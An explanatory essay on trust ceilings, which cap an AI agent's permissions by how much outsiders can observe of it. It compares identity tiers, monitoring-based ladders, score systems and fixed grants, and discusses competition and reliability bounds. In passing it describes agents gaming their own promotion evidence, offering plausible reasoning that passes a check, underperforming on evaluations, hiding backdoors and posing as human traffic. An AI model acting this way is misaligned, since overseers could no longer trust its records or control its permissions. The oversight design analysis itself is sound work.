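# Trust ceilings for opaque AI agents: effects on developers' incentives and on competition

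## What a trust ceiling is and what it means to observe an agent

A trust ceiling is a limit on what an AI agent may do, based on how much outsiders can observe about the agent. Good behaviour alone cannot lift it. It is primarily a security measure, but it also changes what a developer gains by opening an agent to inspection, and so may change which developers can compete.

Suppose an online shop uses two AI agents from different suppliers to answer customers. Each agent has handled 5,000 enquiries without a justified complaint, and both suppliers now want their agents to issue refunds as well. The first supplier gives the shop a full log of every message the agent received, every order it looked up and every tool it called. The second supplier lets the shop see only its agent's answers. The shop allows the first agent to issue refunds of up to $50 but keeps the second on answering questions,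 although their records are equally good. The shop would not change its decision about the second agent however many more months passed without a justified complaint, but it might if the supplier provided a log.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email, changing files or making payments, with limited human involvement. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree: an image classifier has little, while a language model that can book a holiday for its user has much more. The paper also distinguishes the developer, who builds a system, from the deployer, who runs it and serves it to users. The shop is the relying party, which decides what an agent may do on its systems. A permission is a kind of action that the relying party allows. It can be as narrow as read-only access to particular rows of a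 database, an example given in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). A trust score is a number that summarizes the evidence on an agent's past behaviour. An agent is opaque if outsiders can see little beyond its inputs and outputs.

### The rule

The shop's policy fits in one line:

permission = min(earned level, ceiling set by observability)

An agent's earned level depends on its conduct. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) uses a fairly typical scheme with levels from 0 to 5. A readiness score combines trust, stability and risk with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent rises one level only after several consecutive scores exceed the top of its current level by a set margin, but one sharp drop can lower its level at once. The weights are design choices that nobody has calibrated against data, and the levels exist only in a simulator, where they control no real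 permissions. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, describes a more practical scheme. Every new agent starts on probation, able only to read and list, however well it did in tests. Its later tier depends on a score over its last 50 actions.

An agent's conduct does not affect its ceiling. Suppose refunds need level 4, and the second supplier's agent has earned level 5 but has a ceiling of 2. Its trust level is min(5, 2) = 2, and another year without a fault would not raise it. If the supplier opens the log and the shop raises the ceiling to 4, the agent can issue refunds the same day.

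A trust ceiling differs from a score that merely deducts points for opacity, because good behaviour can make up for lost points but cannot raise a ceiling. If a platform weights conduct at 80% and observability at 20%, and requires a score of 0.75 before it allows refunds, an agent that reveals nothing but behaves perfectly scores 0.80 and qualifies. In Nomotic's *Verifiable Trust*, a scoring scheme for agents, one violation lowers trust by as much as five successes raise it, so an agent can still make up the loss. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an individual working draft intended as information and not as an internet standard, separates an agent's score from its ceiling. An agent whose operator has merely asserted its affiliation may score 0.85 out of 1 and still, without a further certificate, be allowed only to run queries.

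Under the min rule, raising an agent's earned level or its ceiling has an immediate effect only if that term is the lower of the two. An agent with an earned level of 1 and a ceiling of 2 gains nothing today from better logs, which would raise only the ceiling. The immediate pressure to make agents easier to observe therefore falls on developers whose agents have earned a higher level than the ceiling lets them use. A new firm reaches the ceiling later, but a sensible firm will plan for it when deciding what to record.

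Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, formalize a close relative of the rule. A user's grant fixes a set B of permitted effects. While the agent works, the system may propose a set P of active permissions, and a monitor outside the agent's control reduces it to P ∩ B, the part within B. Good results can affect how much of B is active, but only a new grant can change B. Results can't change B because test passes, error rates and task histories often come from the same session that would gain from a promotion, which gives that session some control over the evidence. They prove that no change in the agent can produce an effect outside what users have granted, provided the monitor checks every protected action and correctly bounds what each one can do. A change the monitor doesn't detect can break the second condition, so even a fixed ceiling depends on some observation.

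Zhang and Zhang's use of sets is also more exact than a ladder of levels, because access to a local secret and access to a remote service are different powers, and neither includes the other. The min rule is a simplification that works where permissions can be ranked, as read, write and pay roughly can. The larger difference is that Zhang and Zhang's ceiling depends on what the user granted, while a trust ceiling depends on what outsiders can see, which the developer can change.

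### The layers of observability

Observability is how much an outsider can learn about an agent, and it has at least five layers.

| Layer | What it contains | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the operator | Which person or firm runs the agent and answers for it | The deployer, and others if the deployer attaches an identifier |
| Log of actions | Inputs, tool calls and outputs | The deployer; each tool provider has the part that touches its own service |
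| Visible reasoning | Intermediate steps that the model writes out before it acts | The developer, and others if the developer passes it on |
| Model internals | Weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), activations, architecture | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Development and testing records | Training data, source code, results of safety tests | The developer |

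The same agent can be transparent to one party and opaque to another. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by what they can access. A model's owner has white-box access, which covers the weights and the training records. A company that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, which covers prompts, logs and tool-call traces but not the weights. A regulator who arrives after an incident has black-box access, which covers inputs and outputs, and needs the cooperation of the model's holder to see more. The shop is in the regulator's position with its second supplier. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), nobody sees everything, because outside researchers and users often encounter behaviour that never appeared in a developer's controlled tests. The same paper finds that competition makes companies more guarded about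 their data and architectures.

Black-box, grey-box and white-box access are steps on a single scale of access to a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats access to development records separately, as "outside-the-box" access, because a person can have all of a model's weights and know nothing about how its developer trained or tested it. For example, an unknown operator might run an agent on rented servers using an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. Anyone can inspect the model's internals, but outsiders cannot see who the operator is, what instructions the agent has or what it did last week. The development records may be closed too. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that outsiders cannot see the training data behind the leading models of OpenAI, Google and Meta, even though Meta had released weights for download. A large company's agent, by contrast,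 often has a known operator and good logs but a secret model.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that visible reasoning helps evaluators tell a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or underperforms. But Kolt warns that the written steps may not match how the model reached its decision. Visible reasoning deserves some weight in a trust ceiling, but probably less than a log entry showing that the agent issued a refund, because the reasoning is only more text from the system under examination.

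How much each layer matters depends on the action and on the failure the relying party fears. For small refunds, identity and a log give the shop most of what it needs, because it has to know where the money went and whom to bill. A bank worried about a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by some trigger, learns little from a clean log if the trigger has not yet occurred. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* cites evidence that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors. In Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), the check on whether an agent keeps within its declared bounds also depends on how observable the agent is. A single observability number would hide these differences, and requiring every layer for every action would be far more than a $50 refund warrants.

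### Why a relying party would want to see more

Chan and colleagues argued for visibility into AI agents early, when agents were still unreliable at simple tasks. By visibility they mean information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. An agent that works without a human in the loop can take many consequential actions before anyone notices a problem. Testing before release is not enough, because users and deployers later fine-tune the system, connect it to new tools or give it new goals. Chan and colleagues examine identifiers that mark an agent's requests, real-time monitoring, and activity logs, which together cover the table's first two layers and part of the third. They do not call for immediate adoption. Because logging what agents do for people comes close to logging what those people do, they want the amount of information collected to rise with the risk of the activity.

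Kolt reaches a similar conclusion from economics and the law of agency, which study what happens when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent. The principal knows less than the agent both before and after hiring. A job candidate knows more about their own competence than the employer does, and after hiring them, the employer may struggle to tell whether they did the work well. The same two problems arise with AI. A buyer can hardly know in advance whether a general assistant will manage a specialized business task, and success on a measurable goal, such as profit, can conceal bad conduct on goals that are harder to measure.

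AI agents could in principle be easier to supervise than people, because they can record their activity automatically and researchers can run experiments on them that nobody could run on an employee. Kolt nonetheless calls them black boxes. They are technically opaque because the science of explaining what a language model computes is immature, and institutionally opaque because people outside the leading companies have little information about their design and safety testing. A developer can fix the institutional problem by handing over logs and test results, but it can't fix the technical one just by choosing to. A ceiling that required a full explanation of the model's computations would therefore work as a flat ban and give developers no incentive to disclose more.

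### Two predictions

Chan and colleagues' paper contains two competing predictions about how such limits affect a market. The hopeful one is that developers will open up, because developers and deployers have a reason to adopt identifiers or similar measures if providers of tools and services make access conditional on them. The worrying one is that if useful services turn away agents from uncertified deployers, users will feel strong pressure to choose certified ones, even those that log too much or serve a user's language badly. A concentrated market makes this dependence worse. In this second prediction, the ceiling protects established firms against new entrants.

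Suppose a large payments platform introduces a ceiling on a known date. If the hopeful prediction is right, the share of agents with verified operators and usable logs rises after that date, most steeply among agents whose records already justified more trust than the ceiling allowed. Small and young developers share in the rise, and new firms keep entering at about the old rate. If the ceiling protects incumbents, high permissions become concentrated among firms that were already large. Entrants' agents stay at the ceiling or disappear, and customers move to incumbents' agents that behave no better.

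An overall rise in openness would be little help in testing the two predictions, because incumbents run most of the agents and could account for the whole rise. A better test would compare disclosure by firm size and age with the same figures from a similar platform that imposed no ceiling. Both predictions could also be right, with fewer developers surviving and the survivors being more open. Some developers may neither open up nor leave. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent can avoid the official interface and use a website as a person would. The platform's count of agents would then fall while its apparently human traffic grew. Nobody has published data of this kind for agents, so the nearest evidence comes from other markets.

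### Borrowers and companies as comparisons

Lenders have long had to judge applicants with thin files, meaning records too short or sparse to support a reliable score. They can supplement these with alternative data, which is evidence from outside the standard record, such as rent payments or bank cash flow. A borrower who lets a lender read a bank account is doing roughly what a developer does by opening a log, and later repayment shows whether the extra evidence was any good. Hood explicitly draws the parallel with credit bureaus and gives new agents, whose files are thin, a neutral score between 0.40 and 0.60 until evidence accumulates. Unlike a borrower with a thin file, an opaque agent may have a long record. An owner can also copy a trained system at will, so a thousand copies can fill a file in a day, and all of them may share one fault. An auditor with access can examine a model's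 weights, a kind of access no lender has to a borrower's mind. Agents can also change more suddenly than borrowers do. Zhang and Zhang list a new model, tool, memory or subagent among the changes after which an old evaluation may describe a different agent.

Rules that make companies publish accounts or other information are a second comparison, in some ways a closer one. The party that discloses is a firm, it pays for the disclosure, and its rivals can read the result. Researchers can also see which companies were open before a rule arrived and what happened to the others afterwards. But a company reports every quarter or year on an organization that changes slowly, while an agent generates records by the second and an update can make last month's test results obsolete. An agent's logs may also expose the affairs of the firm's customers, whereas accounts mostly expose the firm's own, and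 Chan and colleagues note that data-protection law may treat the logs as personal data. Finally, a state can require every firm above some size to disclose, whereas a developer who dislikes a ceiling can disclose nothing and accept the lower level of permission. Company evidence is therefore a better guide to the burdens of openness, and to who bears them, than to how many developers would choose it.

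## How existing designs tie permissions to observability

The shop in the refund example could set its ceiling by judgement because it had only two suppliers, but a platform that deals with thousands of agents needs a written rule. Engineers and researchers have proposed several, most of them in 2026, and the proposals differ mainly in the evidence used to set the limit. That evidence may be proof of who runs the agent, the monitoring a deployer has installed, the permission a user granted at the start, or the records that remain after a decision.

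### Proof of identity

Hood's specification, AGTP-TRUST, sorts agents into three tiers by the proof of identity that operators supply at registration. To qualify an agent for Tier 1, "Verified", an operator can prove that it controls the internet domain it claims, enter the agent's founding record in a public log, or prove control of both a domain and a blockchain address. In Tier 2, "Org-Asserted", the operator names an organization without proof. Tier 3 is for experiments, and its agents may not run in production.

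Tier 1 agents are eligible for everything the protocol covers, including payments and delegation to other agents. Tier 2 agents may only query documents and knowledge bases, unless they obtain a further certificate that cryptographically ties their identity to their connection. The trust score is separate from the tier. Hood compares a Tier 2 agent that scores 0.85 but may only run queries with a Tier 1 agent that has a poor history and scores 0.30 but is still eligible to move money. Each relying party sets the minimum score it will accept, so a careful shop would turn the second agent away.

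In Hood's parallel with credit bureaus, a registered identifier takes the place of a social security number, and signed records of an agent's actions take the place of a payment history. Each scoring firm keeps its own formula, so one agent may have several different scores. Hood invites the existing bureaus to enter the business and writes that the specification "favors neither incumbents nor new entrants", referring to the firms that sell scores. Among firms that sell agents, the scoring guidance favours those with older agents, because an older agent with a clean history should score higher than a new one, which starts in the neutral band. The ceiling puts entrants at less of a disadvantage, because a week-old firm can prove that it controls its domain about as easily as a large one can.

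Lifting the ceiling requires little. If the shop's second supplier proves control of its domain, its agent can enter Tier 1 and become eligible to issue refunds, even though the shop still sees only the agent's answers. The tiers cover the operator's identity but not the log, the reasoning or anything deeper. Some of those layers do affect the score. Hood recommends that weak evidence about an agent's origin or execution lower the whole score even when the agent's conduct is good, but scoring firms can ignore this advice.

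Enforcement also has a gap. When a server loads an agent's identity document, it must accept the tier the operator wrote in it, even if the registration record shows a lower one. The server then announces that tier in its replies, and relying parties may act on the announcement without further checks. A relying party that checks the issuer's key against its own trusted list should catch a false claim, but one that reads only the announcement is relying on the operator's unverified claim. Hood has not yet written the procedure for moving an agent from Tier 2 to Tier 1, or for withdrawing Tier 1 from an operator that loses its domain.

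The draft is not settled. Hood posted the first version in May 2026 and version 03 on 30 October. It comes from one company, Nomotic, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has not endorsed it.

Microsoft's *Trust score calibration*, a guide to scoring agents, instead counts identity toward an agent's score. A registered agent with a verified sponsor starts at 600 points, and one without a sponsor starts at 450. Good conduct can apparently make up the 150-point difference. *ATTP* (Sharif, 2026), another individual internet draft, proposes five trust levels with limits on actions, and a payments draft by Sharif derives an agent's spending limit from its trust score.

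### The monitoring a deployer has installed

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, comes closer to a ceiling based on observability. It sorts agents into four levels named after job titles. An Intern agent reads and reports. A Junior agent proposes actions and waits for a human to approve each one. A Senior agent acts and notifies people afterwards, and a Principal agent works alone within an approved domain. The framework gives refunds within set limits as an example of Senior work, so the shop would have to bring its agent up to that level.

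To be promoted, an agent must pass five gates covering performance, security, business value, incidents and sign-off. To become Senior, it needs four weeks as a Junior, accuracy above 95%, a penetration test, no critical incidents, and approval from its technical owner, its business owner and the security team. To become Principal, it needs eight more weeks, accuracy above 99%, adversarial testing and approval from a risk committee. Every agent also spends two weeks as an Intern, so reaching Principal takes at least fourteen weeks.

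The monitoring enters through a separate part of the framework, which describes three sets of tools and the levels that each supports:

| Tools | What they show of the agent's behaviour | Time to build | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Structured logs, tracing of calls to the model | 2–3 weeks | Junior |
| Production | The same, plus detection of unusual behaviour | 4–6 weeks | Senior |
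| Enterprise | Tracing, continuous detection of unusual behaviour, automated analysis of text | 8–12 weeks | Principal |

An agent with a perfect record on the basic tools therefore stays a Junior, and the company raises the limit by installing better monitoring. This is a soft version of the min rule with the tools as the ceiling, because none of the five gates depends on which tools are in place. A company could pass them all on the basic set and promote its agent, unless somebody on the security team objected.

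The framework is meant for organizations that govern agents they run themselves, so the pressure to observe more falls first on the deployer. It reaches the developer when an agent doesn't provide the information required for monitoring. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance wants deployers to be able to retrieve the rationale for an agent's decisions, and a deployer that follows this has a reason to prefer a supplier that provides it. The weeks of setup work are also largely a fixed cost, which a bank can spread over a hundred agents and a small company can't.

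The performance evidence also has a weakness. A Junior agent advances partly because humans accepted more than 95% of its recommendations, but reviewers can accept recommendations that are wrong. The framework lists approval fatigue among the main risks at that level, and tired reviewers who approve without checking raise the acceptance rate. In the framework's one worked case, an unnamed healthcare IT team got an agent as far as Junior, which is below the levels that would require better monitoring. Reviewers approved more than 95% of that agent's recommendations unchanged.

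### Scores without a separate ceiling

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* makes a useful contrast, because the agent's tier follows a performance score:

score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

Each part runs from 0 to 100. Agents with scores up to 40 stay on probation, and those from 41 to 70 can also write, with human approval for risky actions. Those from 71 to 90 can execute and modify, and those from 91 have full access with an audit afterwards. To rise, an agent must stay five points above the bottom of the next tier throughout its window of 50 actions. It falls immediately if its safety score drops below a floor or if the system detects an injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in something the agent reads.

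Opacity can lower an agent's score only through "reasoning quality", which shares the compliance component, worth 20% of the total, with obedience to guardrails. An agent with 100 everywhere else and 0 for compliance would score 80, which is enough for the third tier. The top tier requires 96, so even an agent with perfect marks elsewhere needs a compliance score of at least 80 (80 + 0.2 × 80 = 96). If withholding its reasoning loses an agent more than 20 compliance points, it cannot reach the top tier, however accurate it is. A points system with a high enough threshold can thus act as a ceiling even if nobody designed it as one. Whether this one does depends on how the operator divides the compliance points between reasoning and guardrails.

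The check before each action tests only whether the agent provided reasoning, so any plausible text will pass.

AWS's design does not need an observability ceiling because it already assumes a good deal of observability. A gateway outside the agent handles every tool call, and the system records the agent's reasoning, plan, action and result. An agent that did not use the gateway would have no permissions to limit. The system observes all agents in about the same depth, and a developer gains nothing by handing over weights or test results. It applies a strict minimum only to teams of agents, where a delegated action gets the lowest tier in the chain. If an agent with full access delegates an action to a helper on probation, that action is limited to reading and listing.

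Of these designs, BASIS, an agent governance package published by the company Vorion, comes closest to a trust ceiling based on observability itself. It has eight tiers, from T0 to T7, and 23 factors. Competence, reliability and observability are compulsory from T1, transparency from T2 and proof of identity from T3. An agent that fails on observability therefore cannot rise above T0, a sandbox with no external access.

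In practice the condition may not hold. The package also contains a function that converts a total score directly into a tier, so 720 points give T4 regardless of the separate factor scores. A system that uses only that function has no observability gate. According to Vorion's *BASIS conformance*, implementers also certify themselves by running a test suite on their own systems and publishing a fingerprint of the report. Because observability is a single number, an agent with excellent logs and a secret model could get the same observability score as one with poor logs and an open model.

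### A limit that no record can raise

Zhang and Zhang cite several frameworks that let agents earn autonomy, including those from AWS and the Cloud Security Alliance. They accept gradual promotion as long as it stops at a boundary that the agent's performance cannot move. Suppose a shop grants an agent a ceiling B of reading orders, answering customers and refunding up to $50, but at first activates only reading and answering. After 500 good answers, the system proposes adding refunds and the power to cancel orders. The monitor approves only permissions within B, so the agent can now issue refunds but cannot cancel orders unless the shop makes a new grant.

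An agent can often produce the evidence for its own promotion, so a hijacked agent can supply whatever record the next permission level requires. Zhang and Zhang prove that when an agent's own conduct can satisfy every condition for promotion, the guaranteed limit on its permissions is the highest level it can reach. Its current level offers no extra protection against an attacker. A lower limit holds only if some condition is outside the agent's control, such as an independent evaluation, a human countersignature or a calendar date.

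By that test, the Cloud Security Alliance's ladder does better than the criticism suggests. Its gates include a minimum number of weeks, penetration tests and named human approvers, none of which the agent controls. AWS's design does less well, because a sustained score is enough for promotion. Some of its evidence still comes from outside the agent, since it plants test cases with known answers in the agent's traffic and lowers the safety score when human operators reject the agent's proposals.

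The shop can still use evidence that the agent produces to set permissions below the ceiling. A high error rate is a good reason not to let an honest but clumsy agent issue refunds. If the evidence is false, the agent gets no more authority than the shop had already accepted as the worst case. Zhang and Zhang add that unused permissions should lapse, because otherwise the agent's active authority gradually rises to the ceiling and stays there.

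Opacity reduces what an agent can do under this ceiling, even though it doesn't set the ceiling, because the monitor needs an upper bound on what each action could cause. Zhang and Zhang accept that outside services are opaque and that a working monitor must therefore overestimate their effects and refuse some harmless actions. For example, a tool that looks up a customer's address might also send it to a third party. If the monitor can't rule that out, it must treat the call as sending data, and it blocks the call when sending data lies outside B. A supplier that lets the shop inspect the tool can get the same call approved, so developers have a reason to open up even when the limit isn't defined in terms of observability.

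A second guard disadvantages agents that change often, because each grant lists the permitted kinds of change and any other change suspends it. An agent whose supplier replaces the model overnight could lose its permissions even if its requests stay the same. How often this would happen is unknown, because Zhang and Zhang offer a formal model and have not measured its drawbacks in practice. They also let the user choose the ceiling, B, and note that it protects little if set high and interrupts useful work if set low.

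*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) also sets a fixed ceiling on an agent's authority and adjusts the authority below it as the evidence changes, but it pays more attention to evidence going stale. A test result counts only while it is valid and applies to present conditions. If a company tested its trading agent in calm markets, the agent may lose the right to trade alone when prices start to swing, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. The system numbers each version of an agent's authority. If it approves an order under version 41 and then cuts the trading limit, creating version 42, the gateway rejects the queued order. Shajari tested the design with a simulated broker in a single domain. Shajari also concedes that a policy requirement protects nobody if the system cannot reliably observe or enforce it, which is a concern for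 any ceiling meant to cover an agent's intentions.

### Records that survive the decision

The designs so far concern an observer who is present when the agent acts. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, is concerned with a bank examiner who arrives six months later and asks why an agent refused a loan. Han defines the verifiability gap as

G = max(0, verification required − verification available)

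The more authority an agent uses, the more verification it needs. An agent that summarizes an application for a loan officer needs little, while one that refuses the loan by itself needs a lot. The verification available depends on whether the bank can faithfully explain the decision and reconstruct the process that led to it. It also depends on who asks, what standard they apply, and how long after the decision they ask.

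Han also expresses the gap in bits. Suppose eight equally likely routes through the agent's workflow could have ended in the same refusal. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the bank's records only narrow the eight routes to four, they supply 1 bit and the gap is 2 bits. A zero gap is necessary for reconstruction but doesn't guarantee it. Han points out that a bank could store three bits of irrelevant data, which would bring the formula to zero but leave the examiner with all eight routes.

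Seven propositions follow. The first is that an institution's "retained verification capacity dictates its authority ceiling", so as agents become more capable, the autonomy they receive levels off at a point set by the evidence, and sooner where the stakes are higher. The second is that firms that cannot rely on an agent's explanations must limit its actions instead. The third, the verifiability tax, is that within a given architecture, controls that fully preserve the evidence "impose a strict operating penalty on system speed, flexibility, and scope".

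Together, the ceiling and the tax describe a developer's or deployer's choice fairly well. Keeping better records allows an agent more autonomy, but it also slows the agent down and takes up storage. A firm will keep them when the extra autonomy is worth more than the tax. The ceiling is therefore a much stronger incentive for a profitable lending agent than for one that sorts post.

Han lists three ways to close a gap. A bank can reduce what the records must show by putting a human in charge of the final decision. It can keep faithful traces of inputs, tool responses and handoffs between agents. Or it can store the exact model, data and settings so that the case can be rerun. A bank can mostly keep traces on its own, but rerunning the case may depend on the company that hosts the model, which can replace it at any time. A bank that rents its model may therefore face a ceiling it cannot raise.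 Owning the model solves this problem. Downloading an open-weight model and keeping a copy also solves it for the model itself, so the advantage is not limited to the largest firms.

The other propositions explain why more records may not help. Han treats the strength of an explanation as coverage multiplied by faithfulness, so records that cover every step but misdescribe how the agent decided score zero (1 × 0). In a chain of firms, the weakest handoff sets the limit, so capacities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give at most 0.2 for the whole chain. Han also expects the ability to reconstruct old decisions to fail around system updates rather than gradually with age. If many firms share a supplier, Han expects one update by that supplier to damage all their records at once. US mortgage lenders already share suppliers. In the six largest reporting states, two systems evaluated between 77.7% and 90.0%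 of automated credit decisions in each year from 2019 to 2023. These figures don't show that any records were lost.

Han's ceiling is the most authority an institution can defend giving an agent, which may be less than it actually gives. A bank can exceed the ceiling for years if no examiner checks. Han's four studies measure how well decisions can be reproduced, but do not test whether banks actually keep their agents within the ceiling.

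### Official guidance

Officials have so far set fewer rules tying agents' permissions to observability than engineers have. US bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in 2026, but Han notes that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI, so it contains no such rule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre has a project on agent identity and authorization. The Cloud Security Alliance matches its logging requirement to Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, but cautions that the Act does not explicitly address agents.

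*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on the website of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains why the problem is hardest between strangers. Inside one organization, people know where each agent came from, and in a federation, a shared agreement binds the parties. In an open environment, a relying party has only the agent's behaviour to go on, which is easy to manipulate. Cryptographic standards for better evidence exist, but there is no widely trusted public service for issuing and checking agents' identities, like Let's Encrypt for websites. This is also a problem for Hood's tiers, because a ceiling based on verified identity works between strangers only if they accept the same verifiers.

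### The designs compared

None of these designs sets different ceilings for black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Red Hat's AgentTrust supports both black-box and white-box evaluation, but as part of its check on declared bounds. A relying party that wants permissions to rise with depth of access would have to write that rule itself.

| Design | What it observes | What it caps | Can the cap be lifted? |
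|---|---|---|---|
| Hood, AGTP-TRUST | Proof of the operator's identity | Tier 2 agents may only run queries | Yes, with a certificate or Tier 1 verification; the upgrade procedure is unwritten |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Behaviour, through the deployer's monitoring tools | The highest of four levels that the tools support | Yes, the deployer installs better tools |
| AWS | Tool calls, results and stated reasoning | No separate cap for opacity | Tiers rise with the score |
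| Vorion, BASIS | 23 scored factors, observability among them | Agents that fail on observability stay at T0 | Yes, by meeting the required factors |
| Zhang and Zhang | Requested effects and changes to the agent | All effects outside the user's grant | Only by a new grant |
| Shajari | Whether evidence is valid and fits present conditions | Authority beyond what current evidence supports | Yes, with new evidence, up to a ceiling the principal sets |
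| Han | Records that can explain or reconstruct a decision | The authority an institution can defend | Yes, with better records, though some depend on the model's provider |

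## How much a record of good behaviour can prove

Han's ceiling exists because a bank may have to defend a decision to an examiner months later. A shop has no examiner, so it needs another reason not to accept 5,000 clean tasks as enough. The best reason is that a clean record only puts a statistical upper limit on how often an agent fails. That limit falls slowly as the record grows, and where failures are rare and expensive, it can stay too high for years.

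### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an agent fails each task with the same unknown probability p, and the outcome of one task has no effect on the next. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. A common convention is to reject any p at which a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. The highest p that survives is the 95% upper bound:

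(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 5,000 clean enquiries the shop can reject failure rates above about 0.0006, or one in 1,700, but not a rate of one in 2,000.

The number of clean tasks needed depends on what a failure costs. Suppose an action brings the relying party $2 and a failure costs it $10,000. The action pays on average only if the probability of failure, p, is below $2/$10,000, or 0.0002. The upper bound on p after n clean tasks, 3/n, falls to that level at about 15,000 tasks. If a failure costs $1 million, it takes about 1.5 million tasks.

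| Cost of one failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tasks needed | Time at 100 tasks a day | Time at 100,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 4% | 74 | Less than a day | About a minute |
| $10,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 | 5 months | Under 4 hours |
| $1 million | 0.0002% | 1.5 million | 41 years | 15 days |

The same formula gives a ceiling in dollars. If each action brings a benefit b, then n clean tasks justify actions whose failure costs up to about n × b / 3. At $2 an action, 5,000 clean tasks justify risking a loss of about $3,300, and 15,000 justify risking $10,000. Unlike the shop's cap on its second supplier, this ceiling depends on the stakes and rises as the record grows. The bound also gives no reason to treat an opaque agent differently from an open one with the same record. In the min rule, the bound limits the earned level.

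For a small supplier, though, 41 years is effectively a fixed cap, while a supplier with a thousand times the traffic would meet the same requirement in about two weeks. Even a rule based only on records, without regard to observability, would favour firms with many customers.

The 95% figure is a cautious choice. If the shop starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the failure rate it should expect after n clean tasks is 1/(n + 2), which drops below 0.0002 after about 5,000 tasks. So a shop that cared only about the average result could allow the $10,000 action after a third as many tasks. Under the 95% bound, one failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the agent then needs about 24,000 tasks in all.

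### Aircraft and cars

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents, in software that controls aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer who starts out ignorant of a program's failure rate can learn from watching it work. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability that the program survives a further time t is

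t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has watched a program run without failure should give even odds that it will run for as long again. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, roughly the standard for the most critical systems in aviation, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Fixing bugs helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent errors show up first. In one reported set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

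Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a tester would wait more than a million years to see a single failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also found an exception for systems that receive few inputs. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a tiny failure rate per input adds up. A system that receives one input a month has far fewer chances to fail, and if each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 16 days. Many agents are closer to this slow system than to a flight computer. An agent that approves a few large contracts a month could work through thousands of simulated ones in a week. But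 somebody must check each answer, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than producing it, and the simulated contracts must resemble the real ones.

It takes a longer record to show that a system avoids rare failures than common ones. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the zero-failure bound to calculate how far self-driving cars must travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers in the United States, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. For reported crashes, the figure is 1.6 million miles. These distances assume that the cars have no failures of the kind being counted. If they have some fatal accidents, it takes about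 11 billion miles to show that they are 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

On a system-safety mailing list in 2025, Derek Jones objected to Kalra and Paddock's choice of 100 cars, pointing out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover billions of miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use at all, when no large fleet yet exists. Both are right, and their two cases roughly match those of an incumbent, whose agents are already widely used, and an entrant, which needs permission before it can build the record that would justify permission.

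### What inside evidence adds

Inside evidence can rule out a whole class of failure. Suppose the shop worries that a refund agent will leak card numbers. Fifteen thousand clean tasks would bound the leak rate at 0.0002, provided the shop would notice a leak. If the supplier instead shows that the agent never receives card numbers, the agent cannot leak them, and the record has to cover only other failures.

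More often, inside evidence only makes failure less likely, which shortens the record the agent needs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates this effect for the 275-million-mile case. Before road testing, an assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that statement. The car needs 69 million miles without a death if the assessor starts with 90% confidence, and 476 million if the assessor starts with 10%.

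The same formula applies to the $10,000 action. If inside evidence makes the relying party 90% confident that the agent fails no more than once in 500,000 tasks, a record of about 3,800 clean tasks is enough. An opaque agent that starts at 10% confidence can still earn the permission in this model, but it needs about 26,000 clean tasks, nearly seven times as many.

The 90% needs a basis, and machine-learning systems are hard to vouch for directly. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests pairing them with simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. For the shop, that could be a payment gateway that rejects any refund above $50. The shop can own the gateway, so it can get some of the most useful inside evidence without the developer's help. This weakens the case for making the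 developer disclose how the agent works, at least for failures that a simple gateway can stop.
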